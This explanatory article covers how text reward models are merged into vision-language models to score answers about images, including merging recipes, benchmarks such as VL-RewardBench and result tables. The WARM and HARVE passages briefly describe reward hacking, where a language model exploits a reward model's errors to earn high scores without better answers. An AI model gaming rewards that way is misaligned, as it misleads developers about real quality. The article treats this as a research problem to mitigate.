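# Building vision-language reward models from the weights of text reward models

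## What is a vision-language reward model, and why build one from a text reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers of chat systems use it in place of human raters, who could not keep up with the number of answers a language model writes during training. A text reward model handles only written questions and answers. A vision-language reward model also takes an image, and its score should depend on whether the answer fits the image.

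The scores have two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In reranking, the weights stay the same. The language model writes several answers to one question, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), a paper on training multimodal reward models, also treats reward models as a cheap substitute for manual annotation when developers build new preference data. A reward model's blind spots affect all of these uses. If it cannot check an answer against the picture, it can reward a fluent description of something that is not there.

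### How a reward model learns from pairs

The training data are pairs. Each example holds a question $x$ (with its image, where there is one), a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the preferred answer wins:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

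Here $r$ is the reward model's score. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This objective is enough to train a strong model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight text reward models with it alone and reported that the largest beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks.

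Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, report several models' scores for two answers to a question about what is still on a tray in a photograph. The better answer is two portions of fries, and the worse one is two hot dogs and some fries. Tulu-2.5-RM, a text reward model that received the question and the answers without the photograph, gave the better answer 0.569 and the worse one 1.205. The difference is −0.636, so the probability for the better answer is $\sigma(-0.636) = 0.346$, and the loss on this pair would be $-\ln 0.346 = 1.06$. Equal scores would have given a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, and exchanging the two scores would reduce the loss to 0.42.

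During training, the loss pushes the two scores apart with a strength proportional to $1-P$, which is 0.654 for the tray pair and close to zero for a pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score of 1.2 means little without another score from the same model to compare it with.

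The tray pair also shows a limit of text reward models. Both answers are plausible English, and nothing in the model's text input favours the fries answer.

### Scores and written verdicts

A reward model of the kind described so far starts as an ordinary language model. Its developers replace the output layer, which predicts the next word, with a reward head, a small layer that turns the last hidden state into one number. Researchers call the result a discriminative, regression-based or naive reward model.

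The alternative is a generative reward model, which keeps the output layer and writes its judgment as text. Given the question, the image and both candidate answers, it generates a token that names the better answer, often after some reasoning. It can learn from the same pairs by minimizing the negative log-probability of the correct label. Any VLM can serve as a crude generative reward model if prompted to compare two answers.

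*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the designs on common data. It reports that scoring models train and run fast but give no reasons, while models that write verdicts are easier to interpret and often overfit less, but need much more computation. The difference in computation grows in reranking. With eight candidate answers, a scoring model needs eight evaluations, while a model that compares answers in pairs needs 28 to cover every pair. The paper also tested a hybrid, which writes a critique and then scores the critique with a reward head, and found that it depends heavily on the quality of the critique.

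Both designs recur in work on carrying text preferences over to images. Li, Lin and their co-authors use merging to build a scoring model. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) train on text first and build a model that writes verdicts.

### What a VLM and a text reward model have in common

In a VLM, a vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors. An adapter then lets the language model use these vectors, either by projecting them into the space of the word vectors or through cross-attention layers, which let the language model's hidden states draw on the image vectors. An embedding layer turns the words of the question into vectors. The language backbone, a stack of transformer layers, processes the image and word vectors, and the output layer converts the backbone's last hidden state into a probability for each possible next word.

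The text reward model has some of the same parts:

| Part | Pretrained language model | VLM | Text reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | no | yes | no |
| Adapter | no | yes | no |
| Embedding layer | yes | yes | yes |
| Language backbone | yes | yes | yes |
| Output layer | yes | yes | no |
| Reward head | no | no | yes |

A scoring vision-language reward model needs a vision encoder, an adapter, an embedding layer, a language backbone and a reward head. Each of these already exists in the VLM or the text reward model. Only the backbone and the embedding layer exist in both, so their two sets of weights have to be reconciled.

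This is plausible because developers fine-tuned both the VLM and the text reward model from the same pretrained language model. In the merging experiments of Li and colleagues, that model is Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters. The reward model, Tulu-2.5-RM, started from it and was then trained on text preferences. The VLM, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, uses the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B as its language model. Meta added a vision encoder and a cross-attention adapter, and kept the language model frozen while training the adapter. Roughly eight of the VLM's eleven billion parameters therefore have a counterpart in the reward model, and each such pair began at the same value. If two backbones had the same shape but no shared origin, a given weight might not play the same role in both.

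### The shortage of preference data about images

Text preference data are much more plentiful than image preference data. Liu, Zeng and their co-authors assembled 40 million text pairs, mostly from more than 40 public sources, and kept 26 million after curation. For images, *Learning What Matters* (2026) pooled seven widely used preference datasets containing about 414,200 samples, of which about 321,000 survived filtering. After filtering, there were about eighty text pairs for every image pair. Wang, Huo and their co-authors also used more text than multimodal data. They trained on 20,000 multimodal examples and 400,000 text examples, which they drew from a collection of about a million.

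| Collection | Type | Size | Size given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynPref-40M | text | 40M, 26M after curation | Liu and colleagues |
| GRAM-R² data | text | about 1M | Wang and colleagues |
| Olmo-2 | text | 378k | Zhang and colleagues |
| MMPR v1.2 | multimodal | 2M | Zhang and colleagues |
| Seven datasets pooled | multimodal | 414k, 321k after filtering | *Learning What Matters* |
| R1-Reward | multimodal | 200k | Zhang and colleagues |
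| RLAIF-V | multimodal | 83k | Zhang and colleagues |

The table does not show that multimodal preference data is simply scarce, though. MMPR v1.2 alone holds 2 million pairs, over five times as many as the largest text set that Zhang and colleagues compared it with. Language models and reward models also curated most of the 26 million text pairs. Human annotators took part only in the first stage of Liu and colleagues' curation, which gathered about a million pairs.

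Images lack reliable and varied labels. *Learning What Matters* lists three of its seven sources (VLFeedback, RLAIF-V and SPA-VL) as built with AI feedback, and *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that early datasets relied on human annotators before later ones turned to AI labels to cut costs. Building the data cheaply introduces flaws. *DT2IT-MRM* reports a style bias in the training data of IXC-2.5-Reward, a scoring vision-language reward model, because a single model wrote the rejected answers. A reward model can then lower its loss by recognizing that model's style, without using the image. The same paper finds that most preferences in such data are strong, so the reward model sees few close comparisons in training.

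Careful labeling is slow because someone has to check each statement against the picture. The annotators of VL-RewardBench, a test set described below, needed about 65 seconds per pair; at that pace, one person would need about 18,000 hours to label a million pairs. Training also takes computing power. Zhang, Yang and their co-authors used 64 Nvidia H100 processors to train on 2.8 million pairs.

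Some researchers try to do without preference labels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear head on a frozen VLM to score a web caption above a corrupted version of it, and uses labelled data only to choose which layer the head reads from. More commonly, researchers reuse a text reward model. Much of what people want from an answer (a direct reply, sound reasoning, no padding) has little to do with images, and the text model has already learned it from far more examples.

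### Two routes from text to images

Weight merging starts from a trained VLM and a trained text reward model that descend from the same pretrained model. It combines their language backbones arithmetically, weight by weight, then adds the VLM's vision encoder and adapter and the text reward model's reward head. It takes no gradient steps, so it needs neither a large set of image preferences nor a training cluster. However, a text reward model with the same ancestor as the VLM may not exist. Li, Lin and their co-authors said they tested only Llama models because there was no suitable Qwen-based reward model.

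Text initialization starts training a vision-language reward model from weights that have already learned text preferences. Developers can train a VLM on text pairs with its vision encoder and adapter frozen, then continue with far fewer examples that contain images. The VLM's own backbone learns the preferences, so developers don't need a second model that matches it. This approach requires a long training run on text and some multimodal preference data, which merging mostly avoids.

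### How researchers test the result

The usual test gives a model two answers to a question about an image, one of which people have marked as better, and counts how often the model picks that one. Random guessing scores 50%.

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 such pairs in three categories. The general category (183 pairs) holds everyday requests about images. The hallucination category (749 pairs) tests whether a judge notices that an answer describes something the image does not contain. The reasoning category (318 pairs) uses exam and mathematics questions with a picture. Because the categories differ so much in size, the benchmark has two summary figures. Overall accuracy is the share of all pairs that the model gets right, so hallucination pairs make up 60% of it. Macro accuracy is the mean of the three category accuracies. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 50.8% on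 general, 72.5% on hallucination and 64.2% on reasoning pairs, which gives 67.2% overall and 62.5% macro. The average Wang and colleagues report is macro accuracy, as their category columns confirm, while the merging paper emphasizes overall accuracy.

Many VLMs score well below 50% on VL-RewardBench because of how its makers chose the pairs. For the general and hallucination categories, they ran four small VLMs on a large pool and kept only the pairs that all four misjudged. Human checks then cut 3,785 pairs to 932. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four, scored only 19.1% on hallucination pairs because of this selection. On pairs drawn at random from the same sources, Gemini models scored above 95%. An accuracy of 60% on VL-RewardBench is therefore a poor measure of a model's reliability on ordinary pairs. A model whose mistakes merely differ from those of the four small VLMs would also drift up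 towards 50% without judging any better, so a rise from 30% to 50% is weaker evidence of better judgment than it seems.

The examples in these two categories come from VLFeedback, WildVision, POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, several of which are standard training sets for multimodal reward models. A reward model may therefore have trained on some of the test pairs, unless its developers removed them.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is larger and less adversarial. It has 5,211 pairs in six areas: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. Experts hired at $250 an hour judged the long answers, and short answers were checked against existing answer keys. The best models tested as judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 72%. Wang, Huo and their co-authors have since measured 91.1% for Gemini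 3 Pro, but that figure is an average over groups of categories, and their safety column appears to cover only the bias questions. The public release omits 500 pairs because of the licence on one source, a collection of hateful memes, so later papers may report on a somewhat different test.

Best-of-N sampling is closer to practical use. A VLM writes N answers to each question, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and accuracy is the share of picked answers that are correct. The merging experiments use N = 8 and take questions from TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, and MMMU-Pro, which contains college-level exam questions. Chance accuracy is no longer 50%. Picking one of the eight answers at random gave 48.2% on TextVQA and 29.2% and 18.4% on the two halves of MMMU-Pro. The highest possible accuracy is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among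 the eight.

The two kinds of test mostly agree. Across six judges, Li and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between accuracy on VL-RewardBench and the gain from best-of-8 selection on MMMU-Pro. Six judges is a small sample, though, and results from text reward models give some reason for doubt. Liu, Zeng and their co-authors found that gains on the older RewardBench, from about 80% to above 90%, did not reliably carry over to other tests. In Li and colleagues' label-free experiments, retraining the reward head on a VLM's own answers reduced hallucination in that VLM's captions by 5.1 points on a standard measure but lowered the head's score on every reward benchmark.

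## How is a text reward model merged into a vision-language model?

Li and colleagues take the vision encoder and the adapter from the VLM and the reward head from the text reward model, so only the transformer layers and the embedding layer need arithmetic. With $V$ for the VLM, $R$ for the text reward model and $M$ for merged weights, the new model is

$$\theta^{M} = \{\theta^{V}_{\text{vision}},\ \theta^{V}_{\text{adapter}},\ \theta^{M}_{\text{emb}},\ \theta^{M}_{\text{layers}},\ \theta^{R}_{\text{head}}\}$$

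The VLM's output layer is missing from this list, so the merged model cannot write text.

Meta trained the adapter with the language model frozen, so everything the VLM learned from images is in the vision encoder and the adapter's cross-attention layers, which the merge copies unchanged. The merge arithmetic therefore combines two backbones that learned from text, one tuned to follow instructions and the other tuned on preferences. The merged backbone has to be a compromise because it must work with copied parts that were trained with different backbones, the adapter with the instruction-tuned one and the reward head with the preference-tuned one.

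### The embedding layer

The embedding layer holds one vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and the two parents may not have identical token lists. A VLM can have a token that marks the place of an image, for example, which a text model has no use for. Li and colleagues follow the rules of MergeKit, an open-source merging toolkit, and apply them in this order:

1. If the common ancestor has the token, the merged model takes the ancestor's vector.
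2. If only one of the two parents has the token, the merged model takes that parent's vector.
3. If both parents have the token, the merged model takes the average of their two vectors.

Weighted averaging does not use the ancestor, so Li and colleagues skip rule 1 for that recipe, and each word gets the mean of its two fine-tuned vectors. The other recipes return nearly every ordinary word to its ancestral vector, which discards whatever fine-tuning did to that vector. Comparing averaging with the other recipes therefore also compares two treatments of the embeddings, and Li and colleagues did not separate the effects.

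### Weighted averaging and task arithmetic

The transformer layers hold most of the weights, and Li and colleagues tried four recipes for merging them, alone and in combination. The table uses four invented weights to show how the recipes differ. Its last two rows give the task vectors, $\tau$, which are the differences between each parent's weights and the ancestor's.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
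|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| VLM | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Text reward model | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.15 | −0.2 |
| VLM's change, $\tau^V$ | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Reward model's change, $\tau^R$ | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.05 | −0.2 |

Weighted averaging mixes the two parents in a fixed proportion $\lambda$, the same for every weight:

$$\theta^{M} = \lambda\,\theta^{V} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta^{R}$$

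At $\lambda = 0.5$ the first weight becomes $0.5 \times 1.2 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 1.05$, and the four together become (1.05, 0.6, −0.175, 0.05). The merged weights always lie on the straight line between the parents, which guards against straying far from both. The price is dilution. The reward model raised the third weight by 0.05 and the VLM left it alone, yet only 0.025 of that increase survives. Substituting $\theta^V = \theta^A + \tau^V$ and $\theta^R = \theta^A + \tau^R$, with $A$ for the ancestor, shows that this happens everywhere:

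$$\theta^{M} = \theta^{A} + \lambda\,\tau^{V} + (1-\lambda)\,\tau^{R}$$

The two coefficients add up to one, so averaging can strengthen one parent's change only by weakening the other's.

Task arithmetic removes that constraint. It adds both changes to the ancestor with a coefficient that need not shrink either of them:

$$\theta^{M} = \theta^{A} + \lambda\,\tau^{V} + \lambda\,\tau^{R}$$

The formula that Li and colleagues print omits the first term, the ancestor's weights, and so does their shared expression for the two recipes below. At $\lambda = 1$, the printed formula would turn the four weights into (0.1, 0.2, 0.05, 0.1), which are only the summed changes. A backbone with those weights would be useless, so the omission is almost certainly a notation error. With the ancestor's weights included, the result is (1.1, 0.7, −0.15, 0.1).

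At $\lambda = 0.5$, task arithmetic gives the same layers as plain averaging. At $\lambda = 1$, the formula simplifies to $\theta^V + \tau^R$, which is the VLM's own backbone plus everything the reward model learned. This suits the purpose well because the adapter keeps the layers Meta trained it with, apart from the preference change. The two models' changes can still conflict. For the fourth weight, the VLM's change is +0.3 and the reward model's is −0.2, so their sum of +0.1 is close to neither.

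### TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, attribute the losses from merging to two kinds of interference. The first comes from redundant changes, the many small changes that fine-tuning makes to weights without much effect on the model's behaviour. When a merge averages one of these with another model's important change, the important change shrinks. They found, across eleven task-specific models, that keeping only the largest 20% of the changes and resetting the rest to the ancestor's values barely reduced performance. The second kind is a sign conflict like the one at the fourth weight, where one model raised a weight and the other lowered it. Such conflicts remained after trimming, even between two models, and became more common as the number of models grew.

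TIES deals with them in three steps:

- **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the share $d$ of changes with the largest magnitude and set the others to zero. The share $d$ is the density.
- **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the trimmed changes and take the sign of the sum.
- **Average.** Take the mean of the changes that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros, and call the result $\tau^M$.

The merged weights are then

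$$\theta^{M} = \theta^{A} + \lambda\,\tau^{M}$$

At half density, each parent in the example keeps two of its four changes. The VLM's task vector becomes (0.2, 0, 0, 0.3) and the reward model's becomes (0, 0.3, 0, −0.2). The remaining changes have opposite signs only at the fourth weight. Their sum there is +0.1, so the merge keeps the VLM's 0.3 and drops the reward model's −0.2 before averaging. The mean of the surviving changes is (0.2, 0.3, 0, 0.3), and at $\lambda = 1$ the merged weights are (1.2, 0.8, −0.2, 0.3).

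With only two models, the sign election keeps the larger change when the two conflict. The size of a change is at best a rough guide to its importance. If instruction tuning moved the backbone further than preference training did, TIES will tend to keep the VLM's change in a conflict, even if the preference change mattered for scoring. When the two changes have the same sign, TIES averages them, whereas task arithmetic at $\lambda = 1$ adds them. If both models raised a weight by 0.2, TIES adds 0.2 and task arithmetic adds 0.4.

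Yadav and colleagues tested TIES by merging models for several tasks into one. With validation data for tuning, TIES beat the best competing merge by 0.7 to 3.6 points, depending on the model family. With fixed default settings and no validation data, task arithmetic beat TIES by 3.5 points on one of the four families, a small T5 language model. All the merged models scored well below the separate fine-tuned models. On the larger T5, TIES scored 76.9, while the individual models averaged 88.8.

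### DARE

DARE (drop and rescale), which Le Yu and colleagues published in 2024, also thins out the task vectors, but at random. As Li and colleagues describe it, DARE deletes each change with probability $p$ and divides the surviving ones by $1-p$:

$$\tilde\tau_i = \frac{m_i\,\tau_i}{1-p}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{with probability } 1-p\\ 0 & \text{with probability } p\end{cases}$$

The density is $d = 1-p$. The aim is to keep the two task vectors from changing the same weights, because changes to different weights cannot cancel. At a density of 0.2, both changes survive at only 4% of the weights, exactly one survives at 32%, and the remaining 64% keep the ancestor's values.

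Dividing by $1-p$ keeps the expected value of every change the same, so on average DARE followed by task arithmetic equals task arithmetic alone. A single draw can differ a lot. Suppose $p = 0.5$ and the draw keeps the VLM's changes to weights 1 and 4 and the reward model's changes to weights 2 and 3. Each surviving change doubles, and the merged weights at $\lambda = 1$ are (1.4, 1.1, −0.1, 0.6), whereas task arithmetic alone gives (1.1, 0.7, −0.15, 0.1). In a real layer, each output is a sum over thousands of weights, so these errors largely cancel. The errors grow as the density $1-p$ falls. The standard deviation of one rescaled change is $|\tau_i|\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which equals the size of the change at a density of 0.5 and twice that at 0.2.

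Researchers can combine DARE with either of the other two recipes. With task arithmetic, the thinned and rescaled vectors replace the originals. With TIES, random deletion replaces trimming by size, and the sign election and the mean stay the same. Li and colleagues report that their merged models remained strong at densities of 0.4 and 0.2, which fits Yadav and colleagues' finding that most of the changes made by fine-tuning are redundant.

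### Choosing λ and the density

No formula gives the right $\lambda$ or $d$, so Li and colleagues searched for them. For weighted averaging and task arithmetic they tried eleven values of $\lambda$, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For the recipes with a density they tried twelve combinations, with $\lambda$ at 0.5, 0.7 or 1.0 and $d$ at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. They scored every merged model on 400 image preference pairs from RLAIF-V and broke ties with 100 more. They did this for Tulu-2.5-RM and for Tulu-3-RM, a second text reward model that descends from Llama-3.1-8B. These settings scored best:

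| Recipe | With Tulu-2.5-RM | With Tulu-3-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted averaging | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 |
| Task arithmetic | λ = 1.0 | λ = 1.0 |
| TIES | λ = 1.0, d = 0.6 | λ = 0.7, d = 0.4 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | λ = 1.0, d = 0.6 | λ = 1.0, d = 0.2 |
| DARE with TIES | λ = 1.0, d = 0.6 | λ = 1.0, d = 0.2 |

The column of ones is weak evidence that full-strength changes work best, because the validation set is small. With 400 pairs and accuracies near 50%, one standard error is about 2.5 points, and every setting Li and colleagues tried, over all recipes and both reward models, scored between 46.5% and 58.0%. For task arithmetic with Tulu-2.5-RM, the winning $\lambda = 1$ scored 55.3%, and so did $\lambda = 0$, which adds neither task vector and leaves the untuned ancestor under the reward head. Only the extra 100 pairs separated them. Since the search could barely distinguish the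 merged backbone from one with no preference training, its choice of hyperparameters was close to random, and Li and colleagues themselves call for a better validation set.

For TIES, $\lambda$ seems to have had no effect. With Tulu-3-RM, $\lambda = 1.0$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ gave identical validation scores at all four densities (53.5, 53.3, 54.0 and 51.0%), and the same was true with Tulu-2.5-RM. A likely cause is that the software divided the merged change by the sum of the models' coefficients, which would cancel a $\lambda$ shared by both models. If so, the TIES entries in the table differ only in density.

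Li and colleagues' search also left out many combinations of weights. Task arithmetic with a single $\lambda$ gives both changes equal weight, and averaging forces the weights to sum to one, so they never tried, say, the VLM's full change with 60% of the reward model's. *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each model its own coefficient when merging text models specialized in Chinese, Japanese, mathematics or instruction following into VLMs. Requiring the two coefficients to sum to one didn't lower the best score in many of their cases, but in one case it lowered it by 25%.

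Their work is the broadest comparison of methods for this kind of merge, covering nine methods on six benchmarks, but it did not include reward models. Task arithmetic averaged 38.0, DARE 37.7 and TIES 36.8, against 20.4 for the unmerged VLMs. They suggest that methods for reconciling conflicts between models with similar roles may be less useful when one model supplies vision and the other a skill. That is a reason to doubt that TIES's extra steps help here, although it scored only slightly below task arithmetic.

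Tuning accounts for most of the cost of merging. For DARE, Xu and colleagues searched 100 combinations of two coefficients and a density, each of which required merging and evaluating a new model. They estimated that this search costs $1,644 to $8,044 per benchmark and takes 19 to 46 hours on one GPU. Li and colleagues ran a much smaller search, but their training-free method still needed several hundred labelled image pairs as preference data.

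### Where the recipes came from

The averaging recipe goes back to *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best version, but *Model soups* averaged the weights of several versions instead. It tested this on 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, each fine-tuned on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test. Averaging all 72 gave 79.97% accuracy, slightly below the best single version's 80.38%. A greedy procedure, which started with the best version and added another only if accuracy on held-out data did not fall, reached 81.03%. The gain was larger on harder test sets with unfamiliar kinds of images, where accuracy rose from 47.83% to 50.75%. The same procedure took a bigger image model to 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time.

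*Model soups* attributes the success of averaging to the fact that models fine-tuned from the same starting weights often end up in a single low-error region, so weights between theirs also have low error. The greedy procedure avoids adding versions that left this region, for example because of a high learning rate. But all 72 versions had learned the same task, so the paper did not show that averaging could combine different skills.

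*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), by Gabriel Ilharco and co-authors, introduced the task vector, which is the result of subtracting a pretrained model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version. Adding several task vectors to the pretrained model gives one model for several tasks. TIES and DARE both start from this idea and change only how the vectors are combined.

Two 2024 papers merged the weights of text reward models. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce reward hacking, in which a language model learns to get high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. They trained several reward models on the same preference data, with different training settings and example orders, and averaged all their weights, including the reward heads. To make the models more varied, they started some of them from different checkpoints of the same instruction-tuning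 run. Each model tended to learn different errors from noisy labels, so averaging weakened those errors while preserving what the models had in common. In a summarization task, a language model trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, though the judge was another model standing in for human preferences.

In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to add a skill that a reward model lacks, whereas WARM merges several models with the same skill. They merged a 7-billion-parameter text reward model, descended from Meta's Llama 2, with language models fine-tuned for mathematics or programming. They did the programming fine-tuning themselves and used other researchers' models for mathematics. They averaged the transformer layers, with a weight of $\lambda = 0.35$ on the specialist and 0.65 on the reward model, and kept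 the reward model's head. They averaged the embeddings of shared tokens with the same weights and copied the embedding of each remaining token from the model that had it.

Merging in a mathematics model called MAmmoTH raised accuracy on the mathematics pairs of RewardBench, a test for text reward models, from 68.2% to 85.2%. Merging in the programming model raised accuracy on code pairs from 78.9% to 84.3%. With best-of-16 selection on school mathematics problems, the MAmmoTH merge raised the share of correct answers from 35.3% to 40.5%. A reward model from the Mistral family gained 30 points on the RewardBench mathematics pairs. The Llama-based merges lost two to three points on difficult chat comparisons and about one on safety. Lin and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the reward model, instead of merging, on the small mathematics set that a developer might otherwise use to choose $\lambda$.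 The model learned that set, but its RewardBench mathematics accuracy rose only from 68.2% to 68.7%.

*DogeRM* and the 2025 paper on images have the same four authors. The later method is close to the earlier one, but it uses a VLM in place of the mathematics model and includes a vision encoder and an adapter. *DogeRM* left the more elaborate recipes for future work, and the 2025 paper tries them.

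### Why the old reward head still works

The least obvious step in the whole procedure is copying the reward head, because it learned its weights on top of a backbone that no longer exists after the merge. The head is a linear layer. In the notation of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), it is a single column of weights as long as the hidden state. The score is the dot product of that column, $w$, with the last hidden state $h$:

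$$r(x,y) = w^{\top} h(x,y)$$

The head measures how far the hidden state extends in one particular direction. Preference training adjusted the backbone and the head together so that the hidden states of better answers extended further in that direction than those of worse ones. In a different backbone, the same direction might represent something else, in which case the head would still produce a score, but the score would be meaningless.

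*HARVE* (2026) finds the directions in the hidden states of text reward models that go with reward hacking (long or polished answers that are no better in substance) and removes them from $w$, leaving the backbone unchanged. Across eight reward models, this raised the rate of preferring the better answer by 21.1 percentage points on the targeted kinds of hacking. Changing the angle between the head and the hidden states was therefore enough to change the rankings. A merge changes the same angle by moving the hidden states while $w$ stays fixed.

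How much movement is tolerable follows from the formula. Let $h^R(y)$ be the hidden state in the original reward model and $\delta(y)$ the shift that merging and the image cause together. The gap between the scores of a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$ becomes

$$w^{\top}\big(h^R(y_w) - h^R(y_l)\big) + w^{\top}\big(\delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)\big)$$

A shift at right angles to $w$ does not change the score. A shift that is the same for both answers cancels, because the ranking depends only on the gap between their scores. The ranking can reverse only if the two answers' shifts differ along $w$ by more than the original gap.

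Zero shift would be no good either, since the merged model would then repeat the text reward model's judgments and ignore the picture. For the photograph of the tray, Tulu-2.5-RM scored the correct answer 0.636 below the wrong one. After merging, the same head put the correct answer ahead by 0.225 with weighted averaging and by 1.922 with task arithmetic. The hidden states must stay close enough to the originals for $w$ to keep its meaning, and they must still move when the image contradicts an answer. (Li and colleagues chose the tray pair as an illustration, so it shows only that this can happen.)

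The procedure doesn't train the hidden states to move the right way, but how Meta built the VLM may explain why they would. Meta froze the language model while training the adapter, so the adapter could reduce its training error only by passing image information to the text layers in a form those layers could already use. If the text reward model had learned to give lower scores to answers that contradict the written question, a contradiction with the image might change the hidden states in a similar way, and the head would lower the score for that too. This would explain why no retraining is necessary, but it remains a conjecture because Li and colleagues report the final scores of their merged models but no measurements of the hidden states.

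The available evidence on reusing a reward head is indirect. Lin and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, found that accuracy fell when the specialist's share was large, and recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5. At $\lambda = 1$ the reward head sits on a backbone that never saw preference data, so the decline could come from a mismatch between the head and the hidden states. It could also come from losing the preference training in the reward model's layers, which is diluted as $\lambda$ rises, and the sweep cannot separate the two causes. Li and colleagues tested the same extreme with images by setting $\lambda = 1$ in weighted averaging, which puts the reward head directly on the VLM's own layers. On their validation pairs this scored 47.0% with the Tulu-2.5-RM head and 51.3% with the Tulu-3-RM head, no better than guessing. The best averages reached only 52.5% and 52.0%, though, so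 this is weak evidence that the head needs its own backbone.

In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues avoid this problem by starting all the reward models from one pretrained model and fitting the reward head to the frozen backbone before fine-tuning. A randomly initialized head would distort the backbone's features early in training, making the separately trained models harder to average. The researchers then fine-tune each head with its own backbone and average the heads along with the layers beneath them. A VLM has no reward head to average with, so a merged vision-language reward model has to use the text reward model's head on whatever hidden states the merge produces.

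## Does a merged model judge answers about images better than its parents?

A merged model usually judges hard pairs of answers about images better than its parents do. Eight of the ten merges that Li and colleagues built beat the better parent by 13 to 23 points. When a merged model has to pick the best of eight answers, the result depends on the task and on which text reward model went into the merge, and some merges do worse than picking at random.

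### What the experiment compared

Li and colleagues merged Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct separately with two text reward models, Tulu-2.5-RM and Tulu-3-RM. They used five recipes for each: weighted averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE combined with either task arithmetic or TIES. The two reward models share an ancestor, but Tulu-2.5-RM was trained on public preference collections such as UltraFeedback and Nectar, and Tulu-3-RM on a newer mixture that includes answers written by the model being trained. The main results use Tulu-2.5-RM, which did better than Tulu-3-RM at visual question answering from text alone. The Tulu-3-RM results, which include the highest benchmark scores, are in an appendix.

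Each merged model competes with four baselines:

- **The VLM parent as a judge.** On VL-RewardBench it compares the two answers in one prompt. For best-of-8 selection it rates each answer separately, with an overall grade from 1 to 5.
- **The text reward model alone.** It scores the question and the answer and never receives the image.
- **Random choice.**
- **Caption-then-score.** The VLM parent describes the image with the question in mind, and the text reward model scores the answer with that description added to its input. This uses the same two parents and also needs no training, so it is the most direct competitor to merging.

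For best-of-8, the VLM parent wrote the candidates at a temperature of 1.0, so it sampled from its own probabilities without sharpening them. It answered the 5,000 TextVQA questions with a word or short phrase, and on MMMU-Pro it reasoned step by step before answering. The standard half of MMMU-Pro supplies an image, a written question and ten options. In the vision half, the question is inside the image, which is a screenshot or photograph, with no separate text.

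### Results on VL-RewardBench

The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge got right.

| Text reward model | Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Random choice | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| none | VLM parent | 33.3 | 38.4 | 56.6 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| Tulu-2.5-RM | Reward model alone | 43.2 | 31.4 | 54.1 | 38.9 | 42.9 |
| Tulu-2.5-RM | Caption-then-score | 44.8 | 37.8 | 57.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 |
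| Tulu-2.5-RM | Weighted averaging | 39.3 | 52.3 | 54.4 | 51.0 | 48.7 |
| Tulu-2.5-RM | Task arithmetic | 48.6 | 59.4 | 59.7 | 57.9 | 55.9 |
| Tulu-2.5-RM | TIES | 43.7 | 58.2 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 53.5 |
| Tulu-2.5-RM | DARE with task arithmetic | 49.2 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 59.7 | 57.3 |
| Tulu-2.5-RM | DARE with TIES | 49.2 | 59.1 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 55.5 |
| Tulu-3-RM | Reward model alone | 45.4 | 36.6 | 56.6 | 43.0 | 46.2 |
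| Tulu-3-RM | Caption-then-score | 54.1 | 40.5 | 57.2 | 46.7 | 50.6 |
| Tulu-3-RM | Weighted averaging | 47.5 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 51.5 | 51.2 |
| Tulu-3-RM | Task arithmetic | 63.4 | 66.4 | 57.5 | 63.7 | 62.4 |
| Tulu-3-RM | TIES | 59.0 | 74.1 | 50.9 | 66.0 | 61.4 |
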